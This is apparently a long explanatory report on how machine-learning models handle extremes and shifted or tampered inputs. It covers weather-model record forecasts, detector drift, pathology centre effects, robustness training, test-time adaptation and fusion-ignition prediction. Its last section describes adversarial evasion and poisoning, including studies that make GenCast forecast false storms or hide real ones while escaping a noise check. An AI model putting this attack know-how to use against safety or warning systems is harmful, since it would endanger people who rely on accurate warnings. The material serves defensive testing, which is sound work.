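The selection effect also doesn't explain why HRES beat the learned models. HRES forecasts one possible outcome rather than an average, so in the example its forecast would be S plus a new random number. Such forecasts would predict records about as often as they occur, but the new number would be independent of that day's U. On the +3 days, the forecasts would also average +1.5, and their mean squared error would be 3.75, higher than the conditional mean's.

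Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that HRES has an advantage on records because a single run does not shrink towards the mean. They found that HRES forecast higher temperatures than the average of ECMWF's ensemble for more than 80% of the heat records of 2022. A run drawn at random from the ensemble's range of outcomes would be hotter than that average only about half the time, so HRES must differ from the ensemble in some other way, perhaps because of its finer grid.

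### Two versions of the truth

A better explanation for the temperature results is the data that researchers treat as the truth. No instrument measures the temperature of a whole grid cell, so researchers score forecasts against an analysis. Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice of scoring ERA5-trained models against ERA5, and HRES against HRES-fc0, the analysis from which HRES starts. This is meant to avoid penalising a model for the quirks of a different dataset.

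The two data sets differ most on extremes. On a coarser grid, Van Velthoven and colleagues found 7,754 heat records for 2020 in ERA5 and 4,102 in HRES-fc0, with only 2,548 appearing in both. Zhang and colleagues' main comparison took its records from ERA5, so the selection effect only partly applied to HRES, because many of those cases were less extreme in the data used to score it.

Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the comparison, scoring every model against the same ground truth. This table gives the typical error of forecasts made two days ahead for the record-breaking events that appear in ERA5.

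| Model | Heat, scored on ERA5 (°C) | Heat, scored on HRES-fc0 (°C) | Wind, scored on ERA5 (m/s) | Wind, scored on HRES-fc0 (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

HRES went from last place to first for both heat and cold when only the reference changed. The heat ranking also reversed on cases where both HRES and a learned model had forecast a record, so the selection effect isn't responsible. For wind, HRES had the smallest errors on observed records with either reference, but the learned models were closer to ERA5 on the records that both HRES and a learned model had forecast.

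This makes Zhang and colleagues' result for wind more convincing than their result for temperature. But they also compared HRES with the operational versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, using HRES-fc0 as the reference for all three, and HRES still performed better. GraphCast's developers had fine-tuned it on HRES-fc0, so an unfamiliar reference can't fully explain why GraphCast did worse.

### Scoring probabilities instead of averages

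A warning service needs to know the chance of dangerous heat more than the average of the possible temperatures. Newer learned models therefore produce ensembles, which are sets of possible forecasts. GenCast, from Google DeepMind, creates each forecast by turning random noise into a plausible future state of the atmosphere. Its successor, WeatherNext 2, varies its forecasts by making small random changes to the network.

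Researchers use proper scores to compare ensembles without running into the forecaster's dilemma. A score is proper if forecasters get the best expected result by stating the true probabilities. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the stated probability of a record and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the record is broken and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better. If the true chance is 30%, stating 30% gives an average score of 0.21, while always stating 0% gives 0.30 and always stating 100% gives 0.70. But if researchers scored only the days on which a record was broken, always stating 100% would give a perfect score.

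The Brier score ignores how far a record is broken. A threshold-weighted score takes this into account:

score = ∫ from u to ∞ of [ F(z) − 1(x ≤ z) ]² dz

where u is the old record, F(z) is the forecast probability that the temperature will be at most z, and x is the temperature that occurs. The term 1(x ≤ z) equals 1 if x is at most z, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the old record is 40°C, and the forecast gives a 70% chance of staying below it and a 30% chance of reaching exactly 42°C. Between 40°C and 42°C, F(z) is then 0.7. If the temperature reaches 42°C, F(z) should have been 0 over those two degrees, so the score is 0.7² × 2 = 0.98. If no record falls, it should have been 1, and the score is 0.3² × 2 = 0.18.

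The researcher fixes the threshold u in advance and averages the score over every day. Missed records and false alarms therefore both worsen the score, while forecasts of ordinary temperatures below u have no effect.

### Ensemble forecasts of the records of 2022

Wessel and colleagues compared forecasts of heat over land in 2022, up to five days ahead, from GenCast, WeatherNext 2 and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They defined records using ERA5 data from 1979 to 2017 and used HRES-fc0 as the ground truth. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for record heat was 24% better than the physics-based ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21% better.

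Depending on the forecast range, 39–45% of the observed records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. For example, the temperature in London on 19 July 2022 was higher than all 50 physics-based forecasts made 12 hours earlier.

These miss rates again count only the days on which records fell, so they favour any ensemble that forecasts records too often. Wessel and colleagues also applied a simple statistical correction to the physics-based ensemble, based on its errors in 2018 and 2019. The corrected ensemble's miss rate fell to 9–16%, about the same as WeatherNext 2's, but it now forecast records too often. Only 0.72 records occurred for each one it predicted, compared with 0.97 for WeatherNext 2. The correction improved the ensemble's Brier score by 14%, which still left it behind the learned models. Weather services routinely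 correct their ensembles in this way, so the corrected ensemble is a fairer comparison than the raw one.

Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four learned ensembles, including WeatherNext 2 and a small version of GenCast, with ECMWF's ensemble. They used ERA5 as the truth, counted records from 1979 to 2021, and tested cold and wind as well as heat. Two days ahead, the learned ensembles' threshold-weighted scores were 18–34% better than ECMWF's for heat and 34–41% better for cold. Ten days ahead, these advantages had shrunk to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. For wind at two days, three of the models were 16–19% better and the small GenCast was 29% worse. At ten days, two of those three lost their advantage on winds far beyond the old record.

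The learned models' advantage for heat grew as the threshold moved further above the old record, whereas a ceiling on their forecasts would have shrunk it. When the threshold was two standard deviations of the yearly extremes above the record, they scored 55–62% better than the physics-based ensemble two days ahead. However, this group contains only 28 cases, and some of them probably belong to the same heatwave. Much of the gap arose because the ensemble predicted heat this extreme about eight times as often as it occurred. That error may partly reflect a mismatch between the ensemble's climate and that of ERA5, which was used to define the records.

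A better score also doesn't always mean better warnings when a record falls. With the threshold set at the old record, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement for heat came from days without a record, when it assigned lower probabilities to record heat that didn't occur. On days when records fell, it scored about the same as the physics-based ensemble. An agency that fears missed heatwaves much more than false alarms would gain little from this directly, although the lower false-alarm rate could let it issue warnings at a lower forecast probability.

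WeatherNext 2 missed fewer records in Wessel and colleagues' test, but its developers had fine-tuned it on HRES-fc0, the dataset that the test treated as truth. When Wessel and colleagues scored the forecasts against ERA5 instead, the learned models lost most of their advantage, and the physics-based ensemble was better at forecasting whether a record would be broken at midnight Greenwich time. A version of GenCast trained only on ERA5, which they tested on weather from 2020, clearly beat the physics-based ensemble when scored against ERA5 but did worst of all when scored against HRES-fc0.

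Wessel and colleagues then used measurements from 5,778 weather stations, which neither learned model had trained on directly. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for record heat was 10% better than the physics-based ensemble's at three days ahead and 19% better at three and a half days. This is the best evidence that its advantage doesn't come only from the reference data. But 50–52% of the station records were hotter than every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics-based one. A thermometer can record a local peak that a grid cell averages out, so a planner shouldn't treat an ensemble's hottest forecast as an upper limit for a particular town.

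### Cyclone tracks and cyclone winds

People who plan evacuations need to know where a tropical cyclone will go and how strong it will be. In *Can AI forecast the extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) scored each ensemble by how much probability it placed around the storm's actual position. WeatherNext 2 beat ECMWF's ensemble on about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could compare, and GenCast beat it on 78%. In an earlier test on 106 storms from 2021 to 2023, a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 beat it on 68%.

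The learned models still underestimated the strongest winds, especially in the first days of a forecast, whereas ECMWF's ensemble stayed within 10% of the reference on average. The learned models' ensembles also had calibration errors. The relationship between wind and pressure was nearly the same as in the reference data, so the storms had a realistic structure despite their weak winds. The test covered only cyclones that had formed, so it cannot measure how often a model predicts one that never does.

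The weak winds probably come in part from the training data. ERA5's coarse grid smooths out the strongest winds, and a model that reproduces ERA5 perfectly will do the same. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a model, WeatherNext Cyclones, on observations of nearly 5,000 cyclones as well as gridded weather. Its five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by an average of 230 km in 2023 and 2024, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's ensemble. It also predicted peak winds more accurately than HAFS, a specialised US hurricane model with a much finer grid. These are the developers' own results, although the team included forecasters from the US National Hurricane Center. The results suggest that better training data can correct much of the problem.

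### How far one year of evidence reaches

Zhang and colleagues expected probabilistic models to have the same trouble with records, because developers train them on the same historical data. The 2022 heat results are evidence against that prediction, but they come from two preprints that cover the same heatwaves. Neither study tested rainfall, and extreme rainfall is harder to forecast than temperature because temperature varies smoothly from place to place. ECMWF has since given its ensemble a finer grid, so the ensemble may now perform better than it did in 2022.

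The models also trained on different years. According to Van Velthoven and colleagues, the WeatherNext 2 version behind the archived 2022 forecasts had trained on data through 2021. Wessel and colleagues compared temperatures with records only through 2017, so some of their "record" temperatures may have been no higher than those in the model's training data for the same place. Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this problem by using records through 2021, but the small GenCast had trained on data only through 2018. A difference between two models' results can therefore come from the age of their training data rather than their design.

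Even a true local record may resemble events elsewhere in a model's global training data, as Dubai's storm did. The 2022 results therefore don't show whether a learned ensemble could forecast a heatwave or storm stronger than any comparable one on Earth. The most direct evidence is the deleted-cyclone experiment, which FourCastNet failed. Repeating it with a modern ensemble would show whether that ensemble fails too.

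An agency choosing a model for heat warnings needs a narrower test than any of these. It should use thermometers in the towns it serves, fix the dangerous temperature in advance, score the forecasts for every day, and compare the learned ensemble with a corrected physics-based one. It should also report each ensemble's performance on dangerously hot days, when a missed warning can kill people. The results would still be reliable only if nobody had tampered with the observations. Until the evidence covers more years and more kinds of weather, Zhang and colleagues' advice to keep running both types of model remains sensible, even though later work has weakened their case against learned models.

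## Preparing for changes in instruments and conditions that nobody specified

Researchers reversed the ranking of weather models on heat records just by switching between two data sets that described the same days. A model's inputs can change similarly when an instrument or a processing step records a familiar case differently. For example, if the border detector's gain drifts up by 3%, the caesium-137 peak moves from 662 to about 682 keV and the potassium-40 peak from 1,461 to about 1,505 keV. With 1,000 channels of 3 keV each, the caesium peak moves by about seven channels and the potassium peak by about fifteen. A model trained only on spectra with the caesium peak in its usual place may then miss the source.

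A technician who suspects drift can correct it using the potassium peak, which appears in nearly every spectrum because soil and concrete contain potassium. If that peak is recorded at 1,505 keV instead of its true 1,461 keV, the recorded energies are 1.03 times too high, and dividing them all by 1.03 returns the caesium peak to 662 keV. The technician has to know that drift multiplies every energy by the same factor, and has to know the true energy of one of the peaks. A lone peak at 682 keV could be caesium shifted by drift or a different substance recorded correctly.

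### How a model learns to recognise the recording

Training strengthens any pattern that lowers the loss, even one that comes from the instrument. Suppose two hospitals use different scanners, and 90% of the tissue images from one show cancer, compared with 10% from the other. A model that recognised only the scanner would be right 90% of the time, including on a random test split. If the hospitals swapped scanners, its accuracy would fall to 10%.

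Pathology foundation models are large networks that developers pre-train on huge collections of tissue images. They turn each image into an embedding, a list of numbers on which other developers train small classifiers. If the embedding carries traces of the hospital, every classifier built on it can pick them up. De Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, took the 50 images with the most similar embeddings to each image and calculated

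robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same medical centre

If 30 of the 50 neighbours shared the cancer type and 40 shared the centre, the index would be 0.75. Of the ten models, only Virchow2 had an index above 1. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for prostate-cancer models, found that the centre could be identified from the embedding with 93–99% accuracy for all but one model.

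A model can encode which hospital an image came from without this affecting its diagnosis, but De Jong and colleagues also found that the classification errors weren't random, and traced them to misleading images from the same centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* also describes a larger comparison by Kömen and colleagues, who gave 20 models robustness scores between 0.463 and 0.877, where 1 is full robustness. Models with more training data tended to score higher. Kömen and colleagues also standardised the images' stain colours and removed differences between centres from the embeddings, but even together these corrections didn't eliminate the drop in performance from one centre to another.

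*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tunes ten existing models to make them less sensitive to which medical centre a sample came from. Its robustness benchmark covers 28 biological classes from 34 centres, which differ in surgical technique and laboratory protocol as well as in stains and scanners.

The agency could run a similar check by training a small classifier on the model's internal features to predict which detector recorded each spectrum. If the classifier is accurate, the testers should hold out all the spectra from some detectors and see whether the model makes more errors on them.

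### Adding variation to the training data

Random augmentation is the simplest preparation. Each time the training program uses a spectrum, it multiplies the energies by a random factor between, say, 0.97 and 1.03 and keeps the label. The model then has to recognise caesium at any energy scaling in that range. For images, *Benchmarking Test-Time Unsupervised Deep Neural Network Adaptation on Edge Devices* (Bhardwaj, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2022) describes Cutout, which removes part of a picture, and AugMix, which makes several altered copies of a picture and blends them.

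If the training range is too wide, it can include changes that alter the right answer. An 8% drop in gain would move the caesium peak to 609 keV, where bismuth-214, a natural decay product in clay, has its strongest peak. A model trained to allow for that much drift could no longer use that peak alone to tell caesium from clay tiles. Random draws also become inefficient when many settings can vary. Five settings with ten levels each have 100,000 combinations, and the model may fail on only a few of them.

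### Searching for useful variations

Gokhale, Anirudh and colleagues (2021), in *Attribute-Guided Adversarial Training for Robustness to Natural Perturbations*, replaced the random draws with a search. Their method, AGAT, aims to

minimise over θ the sum over i of [ max over α̂ᵢ of L(θ; x(α̂ᵢ), yᵢ) ], with |α̂ᵢ − αᵢ| ≤ ε

where θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, αᵢ for the attributes of training image i (such as its angle), and x(α̂ᵢ) for the same image with altered attributes. The inner part looks for the alteration, no larger than ε, that raises the loss most. The outer part trains the model to cope with it.

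Developers first list the attributes that can vary without changing the right answer, and train the model on unaltered images for a while. The program then takes a sample of the images and adjusts those attributes in each one over 10 or 15 small steps. It adds the altered images to the training set with their original labels, resumes training, and repeats this process at intervals.

The actual search is milder than the formula suggests. At each step, the program reduces

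L_class − β × (λ₁ × feature distance + λ₂ × attribute distance)

where L_class is the classification loss on the altered image, and the distances measure how far that image is from the original in the network's internal features and in its attributes. The weights β, λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the distances count. The program therefore favours images that are very different from the original but that the model still classifies correctly. This helps to keep the labels valid, but it also means that AGAT doesn't necessarily train the model on the worst alteration within ε.

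The search needs to calculate how an input changes when an attribute changes. One multiplication describes gain drift, and six numbers describe how an image is rotated, shifted and resized. But nobody can write a formula that turns a photograph of a metal cube into one of a rubber cube. Gokhale and colleagues therefore used a surrogate function, which approximates the change and lets the program calculate the effect of slightly adjusting each attribute. For objects, the surrogate was AttGAN, a neural network that had learned from the training images to redraw an object with a different size, shape or material. In LLNL's article, Anirudh compares a surrogate to a domain expert who explains how simulated and real data differ.

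The surrogate's mistakes end up in the training data. When β was high, AttGAN sometimes generated pictures containing several objects of different colours, although the task was to name the colour of a single object.

This table compares the accuracy of AGAT with that of ordinary training and of the best rival method on each test.

| Test | Ordinary | Best rival | AGAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of blocks, new mix of size and position | 89.9% | 94.5% | 95.2% |
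| Colour of blocks, new mix of material and position | 59.9% | 65.5% | 69.5% |
| Handwritten digits, rotated, shifted and resized | 21.9% | 39.4% | 41.4% |
| Small photographs with 15 kinds of corruption | 66.4% | 70.5% | 72.3% |

AGAT came first on all four tests, but its error rates were high on three. In the digit test, the model misread more than half the digits even though the developers knew exactly which kinds of change to expect. Some digits had probably moved partly out of view, because the shifts were up to 10 pixels in an image 28 pixels wide. Generating more altered images raised the accuracy to about 50%. Most of the improvement came from shifted digits. On digits that were only rotated, AGAT barely beat ordinary training and did worse than all three rivals.

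### Whether gains carry over to unlisted changes

Researchers use corruption benchmarks to compare how well models handle degraded images. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich introduced ImageNet-C in 2018. It applies 15 corruptions, such as fog, blur and sensor noise, each at five levels of severity, to a standard set of photographs. CIFAR-10-C, which supplied the small photographs for the AGAT test, does the same with another set. These benchmarks measure performance on unforeseen changes only if developers keep the test corruptions out of training.

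Gokhale and colleagues trained versions of their model with only blur, only noise, or both. The table gives each version's accuracy on four groups of corruptions at the highest severity. The digital group includes compression and changes in contrast.

| Training | Clean | Weather | Blur | Noise | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.6% | 70.6% | 69.0% | 45.5% | 71.6% |
| AGAT, blur only | 91.3% | 78.4% | 75.1% | 49.3% | 75.4% |
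| AGAT, noise only | 90.3% | 75.0% | 73.3% | 62.4% | 73.1% |
| AGAT, both | 89.3% | 77.8% | 74.1% | 65.8% | 71.6% |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 83.5% | 60.9% | 74.7% | 75.4% | 68.5% |

Training on blur helped more with weather than with blur itself, perhaps because fog and snow also hide fine detail, but it helped much less with noise. Training on both gave the best average but no improvement on digital corruptions. Adversarial logit pairing, a defence against deliberate attacks, was the best method for noise, but it reduced accuracy on weather by almost 10 points and on clean images by 7. A developer who looked only at the average would see an improvement over ordinary training, from 66.4% to 70.0%.

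*Natural Perturbed Training for General Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2021) also reports gains on changes left out of training. So some protection carries over, but this depends on which change is used in training and which in testing. These experiments used artificial image effects, so they are weak evidence about a new tissue stain or a detector whose peaks have broadened. The agency can test whether protection carries over by leaving one kind of change out of training at a time. For example, it could train the model with gain drift and altered backgrounds, then test it on broadened peaks.

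### Estimating an unknown change while undoing it

Another approach is to wait until the altered data arrive and then work out how they were changed, as the technician does with the potassium peak. *MimicGAN* (Anirudh, Thiagarajan and colleagues, 2019) does this with photographs of faces. It starts with a generative adversarial network (GAN) trained on clean photographs, whose generator G turns a list of numbers z into a realistic face.

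The usual way to restore an altered photograph Y is to search for the z that makes G(z) as close as possible to Y. This fails if the photograph is tilted, because the generator makes only upright faces and the search ends at the wrong one. MimicGAN adds a small network f̂ to imitate the unknown alteration, and minimises

‖Y₁ − f̂(G(z₁))‖ + … + ‖Y_N − f̂(G(z_N))‖

over f̂ and all the z's together. The program starts from an average face. It improves f̂ for 25 steps while holding the faces fixed, improves the faces for 25 steps while holding f̂ fixed, and repeats. A small penalty discourages unrealistic faces. When the altered faces f̂(G(z)) closely match the photographs, each G(z) is an estimate of the clean face.

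The N photographs must all have roughly the same alteration. With only one photograph, the program matched the altered image well but often recovered the wrong face, because it couldn't separate the features of the face from those of the alteration. The lone peak at 682 keV is ambiguous for the same reason. Eight to ten photographs were usually enough to match the accuracy of 100.

Developers need to build an f̂ that can express the alteration, even if they can't name it in advance. In MimicGAN, f̂ has a layer for rotation and scaling, four layers for effects such as blur and colour shifts, and a mask for missing pixels. The method takes about twice as long as the usual search and does slightly worse on unaltered images.

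A more serious problem for high-regret decisions is that the generator can produce only images like those it was trained on. When pixels are missing, many different faces fit the rest of the photograph, so a sharp reconstruction can still have the wrong details. A similar system at the crossing might make the spectrum of an unfamiliar source look like that of a familiar one, so inspectors should be able to see the raw spectrum as well as the restored one.

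### Adapting the model during use

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model using unlabelled data from the new setting. It doesn't need the original training data, which helps on devices with little storage, according to *BoTTA* (2025), a benchmark for mobile devices.

One cheap method uses the normalisation layers that many networks contain. Such a layer takes a feature x and calculates

x′ = (x − μ) / σ, then x″ = a × x′ + b

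where μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation, and a and b are numbers set by training. Normally all four stay fixed afterwards. The method recalculates μ and σ from recent data. If a fault doubles every value of x, then μ and σ double too, and x′ stays the same. A second method also adjusts a and b to reduce the entropy of the predictions, −Σ p log p, which is low when the model gives nearly all the probability to one answer.

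Bhardwaj and colleagues at Livermore measured both methods on small devices with images from CIFAR-10-C. The table shows the results for batches of 50 images and the network they considered the best compromise. The Xavier has a graphics chip that speeds up neural networks, but they ran the Ultra96 without hardware acceleration.

| Method | Error | Time per batch, Nvidia Xavier | Energy per batch, Xavier | Time per batch, Ultra96 |
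|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.26% | 0.10 s | 1.02 J | 3.58 s |
| Recalculate μ and σ | 15.21% | 0.31 s | 2.96 J | 3.95 s |
| Also adjust a and b | 12.37% | 0.82 s | 7.96 J | 13.35 s |

Even the method that needed less computation added 213 milliseconds per batch on the Xavier, which Kailkhura calls "extremely high" in his slides. *Unsupervised Test-Time Adaptation of Deep Neural Networks at the Edge*, another study of small devices, found a delay of 209 milliseconds for its fastest method. That might be too long for a fast-moving drone, but it would be acceptable for a detector checking a slow-moving lorry. Speed can also change which method is best. In *Revisiting Test Time Adaptation under Online Evaluation*, a fast method from 2020 beat a leading but slower one from 2023 when the test accounted for the time each needed.

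Adaptation doesn't replace robust training. Bhardwaj and colleagues also tested MobileNet, a network for small devices, without robust training. Adaptation cut its error rate on the corrupted images from 81.2% to 28.1%. The robustly trained networks had error rates of 10–13% after the same adaptation, though they also differed from MobileNet in design.

At the crossing, adapting to the wrong thing would be a bigger problem than the delay. If 50 tile lorries pass in a row, μ and σ change because of the cargo, and recalculating them could cancel part of a real signal. Reducing entropy makes the model more confident even when it is wrong. Each adjustment also makes the model slightly different from the one that passed the agency's tests.

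### From simulated to real spectra

Many scientific projects train a model on simulated measurements and then apply it to real ones. Lalor and colleagues, whose isotope network improved from 0.754 to 0.904 accuracy on real spectra, made their training data with GADRAS. This program quickly calculates how materials weaken the radiation and combines the result with precomputed detector responses. They added background radiation and drew each channel's count at random around its expected value, so a channel with an expected count of 100 would get between 90 and 110 about two-thirds of the time.

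These random draws prepare the network for counting noise, but every simulated spectrum still contains the same errors in the calculated detector response, and simulating more spectra would not remove them.

Lalor and colleagues also tested adaptation from one simulator to another. The target spectra came from Geant4, which simulates the passage of radiation through matter by random sampling. They covered 55 isotopes, with up to 14 in each spectrum. The researchers knew the exact composition of every target spectrum, which is difficult to arrange with real mixtures, and withheld it from training. This test can show whether adaptation corrects the differences between two simulators, but both simulators may leave out the same feature of a real detector. The two tests on real spectra are therefore more relevant to the crossing.

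### Predicting fusion ignition before the shot

Fusion researchers at Livermore had far fewer real measurements. Their National Ignition Facility (NIF), a giant laser for inertial confinement fusion, can run only about ten full-scale fuel experiments, or shots, a year. A shot achieves ignition if the fusion energy exceeds the laser energy. In August 2021, one shot released 1.35 megajoules (MJ), about 70% of the laser energy. Repeats of the same design gave very different results, partly because the fuel capsules varied in quality.

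*Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction of the First-Ever Igniting Inertial Confinement Fusion* (Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team used this variation to predict the next design's performance. They ran about 30,000 simulations with eight adjustable inputs representing conditions such as lopsided compression and unwanted mixing. They then trained a neural network to reproduce the simulations, because the next step needed about a million evaluations. For the 2021 shot and its repeats, they inferred which combinations of inputs could explain measurements such as the number of neutrons. From these combinations, they estimated how much the inputs vary from shot to shot.

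The new design had a more energetic laser pulse and a slightly thicker capsule. The team ran only dozens of simulations of it and used them to adjust the existing network, a step that could be done in two weeks. They applied the estimated variation to the adjusted network to get a range of likely results. The predicted probability of ignition was 7% for the 2021 design and 48% for the new one. On 5 December 2022, the new design released 3.15 MJ from 2.05 MJ of laser energy.

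Published accounts give different probabilities for the forecast of fusion ignition. *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) gives a probability above 70%. A talk abstract from Imperial College London says the prediction a week before the shot was around 50%. FedScoop's *Machine-learning models predicted ignition in fusion breakthrough experiment* quotes Livermore's director as saying "better than 50%" shortly after the shot. These figures may come from different versions of the model, but only a probability fixed before the shot is a fair test of the model's calibration.

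A single success can't show whether the 70% or the 48% forecast was better, because it is only about 1.5 times as likely under the first as under the second (0.70 / 0.48). The predicted jump from 7% to 48% was more useful, because it identified the new design as a large improvement. Kustowski and colleagues report that later shots with the 2.05 MJ laser also agreed with the model.

The forecast assumes that the inputs vary about as much in the new design as in the old one. If the new design had a flaw that the eight inputs can't represent, the predicted probability could be far too high, and with about ten shots a year the team might take a long time to notice.

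## Testing against deliberate tampering with inputs and training data

Detector drift and flaws in fuel capsules occur regardless of which inputs a model handles poorly, but a smuggler looks for those inputs. Testers therefore have to decide what a smuggler is able to do, then search for the worst input he could produce.

### Writing down what an attacker can do

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can change. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) provide a standard vocabulary for threat models and sort attacks by goal. An availability attack stops people from using a system, for example by corrupting the library until the model flags every vehicle. An integrity attack produces the output the attacker wants, such as "harmless" for a caesium source. A privacy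 attack extracts information about the model or its training data, which a smuggler could use to learn which sources the library lacks.

Attackers also differ in what they can reach. They may be able to alter the training data, the model's adjustable numbers, the source code or the inputs, or only to submit inputs and see the results. Some can choose the labels of the training records they corrupt and others cannot. In a white-box attack the attacker knows everything about the system, in a black-box attack almost nothing, and in a grey-box attack something in between. The crossing could face all of these people:

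| Attacker | Can change | Probably knows |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggler | Cargo and shielding | Whether inspectors stopped him |
| Technician on the data link | Any count in any spectrum | The model, if the file is on the same network |
| Clerk who maintains the library | Training spectra and labels | The library |
| Supplier of a pre-trained network | The network's adjustable numbers | The network, but not the agency's later training |

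The smuggler and the technician would carry out evasion attacks, which alter the inputs to a finished model. The clerk and the supplier would poison the model before anyone uses it.

Few real attackers have full knowledge of a system, but Vassilev and colleagues recommend white-box analysis, which assumes that they do, to test the system against the worst case. The simulated attacker should also know about any defences. Most defences are used because they seem to work, and the next attack may defeat them. Common learning algorithms have no security proofs comparable to those in cryptography.

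*Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (2023), from Sandia National Laboratories, rates the training data, the evaluation data and the trained model as critical for testing against attacks. Much of this testing is therefore impossible if the supplier provides only a closed system and a manual. The paper says assessors should report what they could not examine and the resulting risk.

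### Why small chosen changes do more than noise

An attacker who can edit an input solves this problem:

maximise over δ the loss L(f(x + δ), y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

where f is the model, x the original input, y the right answer, δ the list of changes and ε the largest change allowed to any one value. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the model to lower the loss. The attacker holds the model fixed and adjusts the input to raise it, and can use the same kind of calculation to find the direction in which to move each value.

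Suppose a simple model multiplies each of a spectrum's 1,000 counts by either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and raises an alarm if the total is above a threshold. A caesium source scores 3 above the threshold. If noise moves every count up or down by one at random, most of the changes cancel and the total typically moves by 0.01 × √1,000 ≈ 0.32, so a drop of 3 is practically impossible. But someone who knows the signs can choose each change so that it lowers the total, and then altering just over 300 counts by one each is enough to prevent the alarm.

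Neural networks are more complicated, but many respond to small changes in roughly this way. The advantage of choosing changes deliberately over adding random noise grows with the number of values in the input, so a model can pass any number of random-noise tests and still be easy to fool.

The technician could make these changes, but the smuggler could not, because a steel plate weakens many channels together, in proportions set by physics. A test that allows any small change to any count therefore includes changes the smuggler cannot make. It also misses thick plates, which can remove far more counts than its small ε allows. The agency should use real plates and cargo to test against smuggling.

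Attacks also succeed less often when the attacker has imperfect knowledge. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) cites an evaluation in which such attacks, in realistic settings, succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attacks.

### False storms and hidden ones

Weather models have very large inputs, and their data come from many organisations. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) attacked GenCast, Google DeepMind's learned ensemble model. GenCast starts from two successive analyses of the atmosphere, each with more than five million values on the grid they used. They altered both analyses to make the model forecast extreme weather, roughly a once-in-a-century departure from normal, two days later at 100 populous places on random dates in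 2022.

The researchers allowed the attack to increase the noise by at most 0.25% of the standard deviation of the background error. This error is the gap between a short-range forecast and the analysis that weather centres later produce.

| Target | Noise increase needed for a false extreme | Average shift at the 0.25% limit | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | About 0.08% | +30.7 m/s | 3.07% |
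| Temperature | About 0.08% | +24.6°C | 2.96% |
| Rain in 12 hours | Under 0.05% | +221 mm | 0.20% |

The attack could also hide real disasters. With changes made two and a half days before each peak, GenCast no longer forecast the rain from Cyclone Amphan in 2020 or the European heatwave of 2006, and its predicted track for Hurricane Katrina shifted away from New Orleans. The false forecast for the heatwave showed an unnatural 5–10°C around the North Sea, which a forecaster would probably have questioned.

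The abstract describes the attack as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, but in the experiments the percentage measures the size of the added noise, and the changes cover the whole globe. If 0.08% is the rise in total noise, the changes were about 4% as large as the background error, because independent errors combine through their squares: √(1² + 0.04²) ≈ 1.0008. Such changes are still small, and Imgrund and colleagues argue that someone who controlled one of the roughly 100 weather satellites that feed ECMWF's analysis could alter the data at least as much.

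They showed this by altering the finished analysis, not satellite data. A real attacker would have to falsify readings that the weather centre then combines with many others, choose those false readings before the analysis existed, and keep falsifying readings as new forecasts replaced old ones. The attack also assumed full knowledge of GenCast. That assumption is realistic for the many leading weather models whose parameters are public. Against a secret model, an attacker who learned from one forecast every 12 hours would need about 500 days to run 1,000 trials, a small number of trials for a black-box attack.

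The detection rates come from a test that compares the total noise in the analysis with its normal level. Imgrund and colleagues assumed that the defender knew this level exactly and that it never changed, conditions no weather centre can achieve. This is the best case for this test, but a test for suspicious patterns, or for one satellite whose readings repeatedly differ from its neighbours', might do better. Weather centres already check whether observations agree with those nearby, but Imgrund and colleagues expect changes this subtle to pass those checks.

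Livermore researchers took part in a similar test of FourCastNet, the older model that could not forecast category 5 storms after training without strong storms. Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, tried to make its one-day forecast resemble the weather five days ahead. When they could alter all 20 of its variables, the forecast temperatures were closer to the false target than to the truth. Altering only the temperature near the ground gave similar results. When they restricted the changes to South America, the forecast there changed but did not match the target, possibly because the model mixes information from neighbouring regions.

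FourCastNet's forecasts barely change under random noise. Arif and colleagues report that their attacks made smaller changes overall than such noise, 0.565 times its size for the global temperature attack and 0.105 times for the South American one. But the noise altered every value of every variable, while the attacks altered only some values. Per altered value, the attacks' changes were about 2.5 and 2 times the size of the noise, respectively. The study shows that FourCastNet is vulnerable to chosen changes, but a meteorologist looking at South American temperatures might well have noticed them.

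### How much of the sensitivity belongs to the atmosphere

Small errors grow in every weather forecast, and meteorologists have long calculated which small changes to the starting conditions would most alter a physics-based forecast. Some of GenCast's sensitivity may therefore be correct, because a good model should shift a storm in its forecast if the same small change in the real atmosphere would have shifted the storm.

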